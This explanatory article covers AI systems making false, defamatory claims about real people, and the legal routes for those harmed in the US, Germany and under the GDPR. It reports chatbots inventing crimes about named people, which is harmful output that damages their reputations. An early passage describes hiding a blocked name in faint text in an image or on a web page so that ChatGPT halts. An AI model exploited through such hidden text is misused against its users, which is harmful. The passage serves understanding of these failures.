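OpenAI gave two explanations for ChatGPT's block on the name "David Mayer", according to a news report in the AI Incident Database. It first said that ChatGPT might withhold information about people to protect their privacy, and later that a tool had flagged the name by mistake. It then removed that block. Techdirt suggested that the name might have come from a theatre historian who had been confused on terrorist watch lists with a militant using it as an alias. If so, a measure to protect the historian also affected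 everyone else who shared his name.

The filter caused practical problems for those namesakes. Ars Technica gives the example of a teacher who wants help sorting a class list that includes a David Mayer. Other people could also exploit the filter. Riley Goodside, an engineer at Scale AI, added the name in faint letters to a picture of an equation, and ChatGPT stopped when it processed the image. A website could presumably keep ChatGPT from reading its pages by adding a blocked name to the text.

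A journalist's website would do this by accident, because the byline is on every article. If OpenAI blocked "Anna Keller", ChatGPT might be unable to summarize anything she had published or tidy up an interview in which she introduces herself. A source checking whether she was a real reporter would get an error message. The block would also miss any accusation that identified her only as "the newspaper's court reporter". Similarly, a block on Stephen Wagstaffe's name would have missed Hoodline's headline, which gave his office but not his name.

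### What publishers can do

A newspaper can make each person's role clear on its own pages. It can print "By Anna Keller, court reporter" and "Illustration: Paul Stein" on separate lines and end the article with a sentence about its author. It can also put the same information into the page's JSON-LD, though the evidence that AI systems use these hidden labels is mixed. The visible labels are worth having in any case because they also help human readers.

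searchVIU's *Schema Markup and AI in 2025* describes a test page for invented products, with prices in different formats. None of the five AI systems reported a price that appeared only in JSON-LD. But Claude missed all the visible prices as well, and Perplexity found just one price, so their results say little about hidden labels. ChatGPT and Gemini are better evidence, because they read the prices in the visible text and missed the hidden ones.

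Mark Williams-Cook got the opposite result. In *Schema, LLMs and the Low Bar for “Evidence” in GEO*, he explains that he hid an invented company's address in JSON-LD that broke the format's rules, and language models gave the address when asked. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT & Perplexity Treat Structured Data As Text On A Page* (2026) identifies the systems as ChatGPT and Perplexity. Software that used the labels as intended should have rejected the invalid code, so both had apparently read it as ordinary text. The results may differ because Williams-Cook waited before asking, which gave the systems time to store the page, while searchVIU mainly tested pages that chatbots fetched on the spot.

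A label that a model reads as ordinary text could still protect Keller, since `"author": "Anna Keller"` contains the word "author". But these experiments used prices and an address, and neither tested whether a model could identify who had written a page.

Larger studies have measured whether labels lead to more links from AI systems. Ahrefs, a company that sells search marketing tools, compared pages that had added JSON-LD with about 4,000 similar pages that had not (Linehan, 2026, *We Tracked 1,885 Pages Adding Schema. AI Citations Barely Moved*). Links from AI Mode and ChatGPT changed by 2.4% and 2.2%, which could easily be chance, and links from AI Overviews fell by 4.6%.

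Chen and Koudas found that labels can look more useful than they are because well-cited websites name their authors more often. Across different websites, pages that named an author had 14.9% more citations than pages that didn't. Within the same website, they had 4.6% fewer, a difference that was not statistically significant.

Google tells website owners that its AI features need no special structured data. Practical Ecommerce's *Google Says AI Optimization Is Just SEO* reports the same advice from a newer guide, which PPC Land's *Google's new guide for AI search* dates to May 2026. This advice and the studies of links concern whether a page appears in an answer. Even if a label brought a newspaper no extra visitors, it could still stop a model from mistaking the author for the defendant.

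There is better evidence for clear visible text. Chen and Koudas compared pages within the same website and found that a page received 15.5% more citations for each standard deviation by which its best-matching paragraph was closer to users' questions. An author page that opens with "Anna Keller is the court reporter of the regional newspaper" closely matches the question "Who is Anna Keller?", so it should have a better chance of reaching the model than one that lists only her articles. The study's questions were about home internet and business software. The cited pages also kept changing over the weeks, so a newspaper that tries this should check the results more than once.

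### One court report in two pipelines

Suppose Keller's newspaper publishes this invented report:

> Bookkeeper jailed for emptying widow's account
>
> By Anna Keller, court reporter
>
> Illustration: Paul Stein
>
> The 48-year-old took €61,000 from a client over two years. The regional court imposed a three-year sentence on Tuesday.
>
> "I trusted him with everything," said the client, Marta Silva. Peter Lorenz, the bookkeeper, had confessed to prosecutor Jonas Brandt.

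Someone then asks an AI search system who Anna Keller is. A poor and a careful system might process the report like this:

| Step | Poor pipeline | Careful pipeline |
|---|---|---|
| Extract the text | Bookkeeper jailed for emptying widow's account Anna Keller Paul Stein The 48-year-old took €61,000 from a client over two years. … | Headline: Bookkeeper jailed for emptying widow's account. Author: Anna Keller, court reporter. Illustrator: Paul Stein. Article: The 48-year-old took €61,000 from a client over two years. … |
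| Choose passages | Only the opening, up to "on Tuesday" | The opening and the paragraph about Lorenz, both with the labels, and a line from the author page: "Anna Keller has reported from the regional court since 2009." |
| Write a draft | Anna Keller is a 48-year-old bookkeeper who received a three-year sentence for taking €61,000 from a client. | Anna Keller is a court reporter. She covered the trial of Peter Lorenz, a bookkeeper who took €61,000 from a client. |
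| Check the draft | Does the linked page contain her name and the crime? Yes. | Does a passage state that Lorenz took the money? Yes. Does the draft accuse anyone else? No. |
| Show the answer | The false accusation, with a link to Keller's article | The accurate description, with links to the article and the author page |

The poor pipeline loses the labels in the first step and Lorenz's name in the second. The careful pipeline processes more text, fetches another page and runs one more check, so its answer costs more and takes longer.

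If the model in the careful pipeline still wrote that Keller took the money, the check would remove the sentence because no passage supports it. The check would be less reliable in the poor pipeline, because "jailed for emptying widow's account Anna Keller" can be read as a statement that Keller went to jail. Developers should therefore fix the extraction first.

The careful pipeline protects Marta Silva less than it protects Keller. She has no byline to label and no author page, and only the paragraph about Lorenz describes her role. If the system leaves that paragraph out, avoiding an error about Silva depends on the model reporting that it lacks the information.

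## What happens when the person complains or sues

James Keene is suing Google, alleging that its AI Overviews described him as the murderer in a case he had helped the FBI investigate. Keene was serving ten years for a drug conspiracy in the 1990s when the FBI offered him release in return for befriending another prisoner, Larry Hall, and getting him to talk. Investigators suspected Hall of killing a number of young women. Keene agreed, was released and later wrote a memoir, which became the Apple TV series *Black Bird*.

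Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes Keene's allegations. In late May 2025, an AI Overview allegedly described him as serving life without parole and cited Wikipedia, although he says the article there contained no such claim. Another allegedly described him as serving life for murdering three women. He also alleges that when someone asked about his net worth, the answer was that the name referred to a criminal, not a celebrity.

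Hall is the one serving life without parole, for a kidnapping. In June 2026 an AI Overview allegedly placed Keene in Butner, North Carolina, where Hall has been in federal prison. That detail suggests the system confused the two men's roles and gave the informant the suspect's sentence. This confusion doesn't explain the three murders, since no court has convicted Hall of murder, but books and articles about the case discuss many suspected murders.

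Keene says he complained to Google on 27 and 31 May 2025 and again after 27 June. He says Google apologized privately and called the statements an unknown error by its AI platform. Bot Mutiny reports that in September 2026 Judge Thomas Durkin of the federal court in Chicago let part of the case go ahead. The judge treated Keene as a limited public figure, which makes his case harder to win.

On 14 October Keene filed an amended complaint with newer statements, the latest from 28 September 2026. They call him a "successful drug/gun dealer" and a former drug kingpin, and attribute a weapons conspiracy to him. Keene says he never sold guns, never faced a weapons charge and was not a kingpin. His real drug conviction complicates this part of the suit, because American courts generally excuse an inaccuracy if the gist of the statement is true. Google could argue that "kingpin" only exaggerates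 that conviction, but it could hardly use the same argument to defend the statements about three murders. Keene demands at least $2.5 million on the first page of the complaint and what looks like $250 million further on, without explaining the difference. Google had not answered the complaint by mid-October, and no court has decided whether his allegations are true.

### What a plaintiff has to show

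Defamation law varies between American states and even more between countries, but a claim usually has four parts. Suppose an AI Overview contains the sentence "Anna Keller emptied a widow's savings account."

Keller first has to show that the AI company published the statement to someone other than her. A newspaper's circulation proves this almost automatically, but only the AI company has logs showing who received which answer. Keene's complaint therefore names people who, he says, saw the same or similar results.

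The sentence must also be a false statement of fact about her. "Keller's reports are dull" doesn't qualify because it is an opinion. A sentence about "the newspaper's court reporter" could qualify without naming her if readers would know whom it meant.

The person must also show that the company was at fault, since it isn't liable merely because the sentence was false. In most American states, a private person has to prove at least negligence, meaning that the publisher took less care than a reasonable publisher would have.

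The last part is damage, such as lost work or a ruined reputation. Many states presume it when the statement accuses someone of a crime, but Tennessee does not. Judge Adams explained in *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026) that evidence of humiliation or emotional distress can be enough there. Wolf River Electric, a solar company in Minnesota, claims a more tangible loss. It alleges that customers left after an AI Overview falsely reported that the state's attorney general was suing it (Lambert, *Defamation in the AI Age*, 2025).

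### Why a public figure faces a harder test

In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), the US Supreme Court held that a public official must prove "actual malice" to win damages for defamation about official conduct, and it later extended the rule to public figures. Actual malice means that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and it doesn't require hatred. The plaintiff must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, a higher standard than most civil cases require.

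Courts justify the rule partly by pointing out that public figures have chosen to enter a debate and can answer falsehoods in public. The radio host Mark Walters sued OpenAI in Georgia over ChatGPT's claim that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights foundation. The judge treated him as a public figure on gun rights because he had chosen to comment on the subject and had a large audience. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) begins its statement of facts with his fame. But the argument that public figures can answer back fits newspapers better than chatbots, because Walters could reach more than a million listeners but had no way to find out which strangers had asked ChatGPT about him.

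It is unclear whether the rule would apply to Keller. In *Gertz v. Robert Welch* (1974), the Supreme Court treated a lawyer as a private figure even though he represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman in a widely reported case. A reporter whose name appears only in bylines could similarly argue that they are a private figure. Keene's treatment suggests that this would be much harder for a reporter who has written a book about a case and promoted it on television.

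Jonas Brandt, the prosecutor, would have a harder case if he held office in the United States, because courts there treat senior prosecutors as public officials and an accusation of theft bears directly on their fitness for the job. Marta Silva, the victim, would probably face the easiest legal test because she would have to prove only negligence, but suing would link her name to the crime in more public documents.

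### Does a warning make the sentence harmless?

AI companies usually argue that they warn users about mistakes, so nobody should take an answer as fact. This argument worked for OpenAI in Walters's case, but the circumstances were unusually favorable to the company.

Fred Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation had brought against the attorney general of Washington state. ChatGPT accurately summarized passages he pasted from the complaint. When he gave it a link to the same document, it replied that it couldn't open links, but after he tried repeatedly, it generated a summary in which Walters was the foundation's treasurer and had embezzled its money. Riehl established within an hour and a half that this was false, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025).

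*ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Walters as the foundation's East Coast media spokesperson. If so, his name had probably appeared near the foundation's in print, which would explain the error better than Simon Thorne's suggestion that their aims were similar.

Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, before any trial. She found that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as fact, given the general disclaimers, ChatGPT's replies about what it could not read, and Riehl's experience of it making things up. She added that Riehl had not believed it. Walters had also admitted under oath that the output had not harmed him, and that admission alone would have ended the case.

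Eric Goldman's blog points out that all suits of this kind are pointless if disclaimers are enough to defeat liability. Lambert doubts that the ruling applies that broadly, because it comes from one trial court and rests on facts that are unlikely to recur. A sceptical journalist with a copy of the real complaint is in a very different position from the First Nation's leaders who cancelled Ashley MacIsaac's concert. Readers also can't tell from a general warning which sentences are false.

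Google nevertheless used the argument against Keene. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), the company told the court in January that, because of the disclaimers, ordinary users would not believe AI Overviews conveyed facts. Judge Durkin found that the parties disagreed about whether a disclaimer had even appeared, which he could not settle at that stage.

Google raised the same defence against Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and film-maker who sued it in Delaware in October 2025. His suit covers 22 statements by Google's AI tools, including that he had shot a man in the leg and been convicted of assault. Google did not argue that any of them was true. Judge Adams would not yet consider Google's disclaimers, because nothing before her showed what they said or which users had seen them. She also noted that Delaware law, unlike the test Google drew from Walters's case, doesn't require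 the recipient to have believed the statement.

### Who prompted the answer?

A company can also argue that the user produced the false answer by pressing for it. Riehl kept asking after ChatGPT's warnings, which supports that view of his case. Research on leading questions also supports it, and Martin Bernklau got Copilot to confirm his supposed crimes by asking about them. If only the plaintiff obtained the accusation, there was also no publication to a third party.

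The argument is much weaker when the question is neutral. Nobody who asks about Keene's net worth is fishing for a murder conviction.

Starbuck's suit contains both kinds of evidence. He says that one woman asked him about assault allegations that a Google tool had shown her, and that another person believed he had joined the 6 January 2021 attack on the US Capitol. Both apparently received falsehoods without his involvement, but he has not identified them publicly, and his lawyer conceded at the hearing that finding them may be a problem. He also relies on output from Google's AI stating that it had given false information about him to 2,843,917 users.

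That number is weak evidence, because a chatbot doesn't normally have access to a company's records of who received which answer, and language models can invent precise figures. Google objected that Starbuck was asking the court to believe a system that he said habitually produced falsehoods about him. Adams kept the allegation anyway, because the only question at that stage was whether it could be true.

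### Can a company be at fault if no person wrote the sentence?

Nobody at Google or OpenAI decides what an AI system will write about Keller, so the companies argue that there is no guilty state of mind. Walters replied that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing it would sometimes make things up. Judge Cason rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been, which is strict liability rather than negligence. Walters also offered no evidence of what a careful developer would have done differently, and he did not rebut OpenAI's expert, who called the company's efforts to reduce errors industry-leading.

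Clay Calvert, a media law scholar, defended the outcome in a comment for AEI (2025) because it rewards companies for warning users and investing in accuracy. The weakness, according to Eric Goldman's blog, is that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts would judge it. A plaintiff can still get around this by proposing a specific precaution. For Keller, that might be checking whether any retrieved passage states that she took the money. An expert would have to testify that the check was practical and that the company left it out.

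Actual malice is harder still to prove. When the defendant is a company, the plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication knew or suspected that it was false. General hostility within the company is not enough. The plaintiff's most promising approach is to tell those people that the statements are false. Starbuck complained on X in December 2023 after an earlier Google chatbot, Bard, had linked him to a white supremacist. A Google employee contacted him that day, but in February 2024 she wrote to him that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. He sent further complaints to the legal department on 31 July and 12 August 2025. All 22 statements in his suit date from 14 August 2025 or later.

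In Walters's case there was no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known the output would probably be false. Adams treated Starbuck's notices as an important difference from that case and refused in July 2026 to dismiss his suit. But she had not seen the notices and did not know which falsehoods they listed. If Starbuck complained about a supposed link to white supremacists and Google's AI then invented a shooting, Google may have known that its system was unreliable about him without knowing about the shooting claim. The outcome will probably depend on whether such general knowledge amounts to recklessness.

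Keene's allegations are stronger in one respect. He says he complained in May 2025 about the claim that he was serving a life sentence, and that an Overview repeated the claim in June 2026. The apology he describes would help him prove that Google knew the early statements were false. Google could also use the apology in its defense, because calling something an unknown error is not admitting to letting it continue.

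As another kind of proof, Starbuck alleges that Google's AI admitted to a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics the company's executives dislike. Adams called the theory sensational but let it stand until the two sides have exchanged evidence, and Calvert (2026) repeats that word when discussing the theory in *Defamation by AI Hallucination*. Such an admission is poor evidence of what Google's engineers did, about as unreliable as Copilot's confirmation that Bernklau was a criminal. Internal emails and test results would be far better evidence, but a plaintiff can demand them only after a suit has survived a motion to dismiss.

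In its motion, Google assumed for the sake of argument that AI output can be defamatory, and none of its three arguments relied on Section 230, the US law that shields websites from liability for what other people post. That left both issues open, and a court may still have to decide whether an AI summary of other people's pages is the company's own speech.

### Germany: Google's own words

On 28 May 2026, the Munich I Regional Court ruled against Google under German law in a case brought by a publishing house with 12 imprints and its subsidiary. The subsidiary publishes books and magazines on technology and history under the GeraMond name. Google's AI Overviews had connected the two with other companies and with subscription traps. According to PPC Land's (2026) English translation of the judgment, the court prohibited Google from repeating a list of claims about the subsidiary, including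 that it frequently changes its name and web address and that it demands money from customers who have already paid.

Google wanted the court to treat it as a host, which is generally responsible for other people's unlawful content only after learning of it. The judges refused because they concluded that the AI Overview was Google's own content. PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* explains that they compared the Overview with ordinary search results, which consist of links and excerpts. The Overview had its own wording and structure, and it began by answering the query with "Yes" before asserting that the publisher was known for dubious practices. Similar reasoning persuaded Howard Winkler that MacIsaac had a good argument in Canada.

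According to the magazine Security Management, the Munich court also found Google's warning about errors insufficient and held that free speech did not protect the Overview because an algorithm, not a person with an opinion, had produced it. The absence of a human author therefore counted against Google, whereas American companies use it to argue that nobody was at fault.

The rulings also differ because the plaintiffs wanted different things. Keene and Starbuck are asking for money, so they must prove fault. The publishers asked for an interim injunction, a temporary order to stop. German courts grant one without proof of negligence or intent if a statement unlawfully harms someone and is likely to recur. Whether Google's engineers knew anything about the publishers therefore mattered much less than it would have in Delaware.

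The order isn't final. Google announced an appeal and said that Overviews are designed to reflect information on the web. No appeal decision seems to have been published. If the higher court treats an Overview as a kind of search result, the publishers would have to rely much more on what Google knew and when.

The plaintiffs were companies, but the argument about whose words an Overview contains would apply equally to a person, and German law protects individuals' reputations at least as strongly as companies'. Bernklau's failed criminal complaint doesn't show how this kind of claim would fare, because a civil court can order a company to stop without identifying a human offender.

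### A right to accurate data: the Holmen complaint

European data protection law lets a person seek a correction without suing for defamation or hiring a lawyer. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), personal data must be accurate, and an organization must take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data without delay. A person can ask the organization to correct data about them (rectification) or, in some circumstances, to erase it. The organization normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two more. If it refuses or ignores the request, the person can complain to a national data protection authority free of charge.

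The privacy group noyb filed a complaint for Arve Hjalmar Holmen with the Norwegian data protection authority in March 2025, after ChatGPT described him as a convicted child murderer. (Norway isn't an EU member but applies the GDPR.) The killings and the 21-year prison sentence were invented, but the answer included his real home town and the right number and sex of his children. Noyb asked the authority to fine OpenAI and order it to delete the defamatory output and adjust the model to stop producing such results.

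Holmen is in a better position under this law than he would be in an American court, because he doesn't have to show that anyone else saw the answer, that OpenAI was careless or that he lost anything. The true details mixed in with the false ones also help him, because they make it hard to argue that the text was about an imaginary man. Noyb argues that a company still has a duty to be accurate even if it warns users that its answers may be wrong.

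The remedy is less straightforward, because legislators had records in mind, such as a wrong address in a customer file, which a clerk can find and correct. If Holmen's story is a fabrication, the model may contain no such record, only parameters that made those words probable after his name. OpenAI told the BBC that the answer came from an older version of ChatGPT and that web search, added since then, improves accuracy. The false story stopped appearing, but noyb considers the matter unresolved because nobody outside the company can check whether the model could still produce it with search off.

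As a workable substitute for correcting a record, the authority could require OpenAI to test for the false claim and suppress it in every version of its product. A blanket block on Holmen's name would also stop the accusation, but it would not be rectification, which means replacing false information with true information, because the chatbot would refuse to discuss him at all.

No decision on the complaint seems to have been published. Jurisdiction may be part of the reason. Companies with a European headquarters generally deal with the authority in the country where it is located, which for OpenAI is Ireland, and noyb directed its complaint at the American parent company, hoping to keep the case in Norway.

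A more useful precedent for AI search is a December 2022 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice. It held that Google must remove links from the results for a person's name if that person shows that the linked information is manifestly inaccurate. The person must provide the evidence that can reasonably be expected of them, but does not first need a court judgment against the website. Keller could meet that standard with her press card and the article. The ruling concerned links to other people's pages, so if an Overview is Google's own content, as the Munich court held, the case for removing a false one should be stronger.

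The right to erasure has exceptions for freedom of expression, so Peter Lorenz can't use it to delete every accurate report of his recent conviction. Keller might not want to use it, since erasure could also remove the information that she is a reporter.

### What each route gives a reporter

| Route | Time in a known case | Cost to the person | Result if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the company | Keene alleges new false claims 16 months after his first notice | None | A correction or a block, if the company agrees |
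| US defamation suit | Walters lost after 23 months; Starbuck needed nine to survive the first motion | Often tens of thousands of dollars or more | Money, or a settlement |
| German interim injunction | Five weeks from hearing to judgment in Munich | Lawyers' and court fees, shared according to who wins | A ban on particular claims, with fines for breaking it |
| Data protection complaint | No known decision on Holmen's after more than 20 months | None | An order to correct or erase, and perhaps a fine paid to the state |

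Complaining to the company is the obvious first step, even for someone who expects the complaint to fail. Walters never asked OpenAI for a correction, and under Georgia law that alone ruled out punitive damages. Keller's letter should quote each false sentence with its date and the query that produced it, so that the company can't later say it had only general notice. She should also ask a colleague to run a neutral query such as "Who is Anna Keller?" and save the result. If the accusation appears, she can show that someone else received it and that no leading question prompted it.

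She would need money and patience to sue in a US court. Walters sued in June 2023. A brief he filed in January 2025, available from Law360 (2025), describes how the case moved to federal court and back and went through three motions to dismiss before the motion that ended it. OpenAI had at least six lawyers from three firms, according to Eric Goldman's blog. Brian Hood gave cost as his main reason for dropping his dispute with OpenAI in Australia. MacIsaac withdrew his Canadian suit without giving a reason.

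Some plaintiffs don't get a public hearing. Jeffery Battle, a technology expert, sued Microsoft for $25 million after Bing confused him with Jeffrey Battle, a convicted terrorist. Although the mix-up was clear, the court sent the case to private arbitration, as Lambert reports, presumably because of Microsoft's terms of use. A reporter who checks her own name in a chatbot may have accepted similar terms when she opened her account.

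Settlements can be quick. Starbuck had also sued Meta, over a chatbot's claim about the Capitol attack, and that case settled within about four months. But he had a large following, and his lawsuit embarrassed the company. A local court reporter has less bargaining power. If a newspaper or broadcaster has repeated the false claim, she may do better to sue that outlet instead. Calvert thinks a plaintiff's chances are higher there because a human editor decided to publish the accusation and could have checked it.

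The Munich procedure is the fastest of the court routes and the only one that led to an order about the text itself. The court heard the case on 23 April and ruled on 28 May, according to PPC Land's *Munich court holds Google liable for AI Overviews defamation*. The judges rejected part of the application, and each publisher had to pay 10% of Google's lawyers' fees, according to the official text at Gesetze Bayern (2026). Interim relief is only for urgent cases, and Munich's courts usually expect an application within about a month of the applicant finding the text. Someone who spends that month waiting for a reply from the company may have to use the slower ordinary procedure.

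How long a removal lasts depends on how the order or correction describes the falsehood. A filter for one sentence fails as soon as the wording changes. German injunctions are broader because they also cover statements with the same essential meaning, and a court can impose a fine of up to €250,000 for each violation. If a court had banned Google from publishing the claim that Keller was "emptying a widow's account", an Overview that described her as "stealing from a widow" would probably put Google in breach. She would need a new order if an Overview attributed to her the offence from the next trial she covered.
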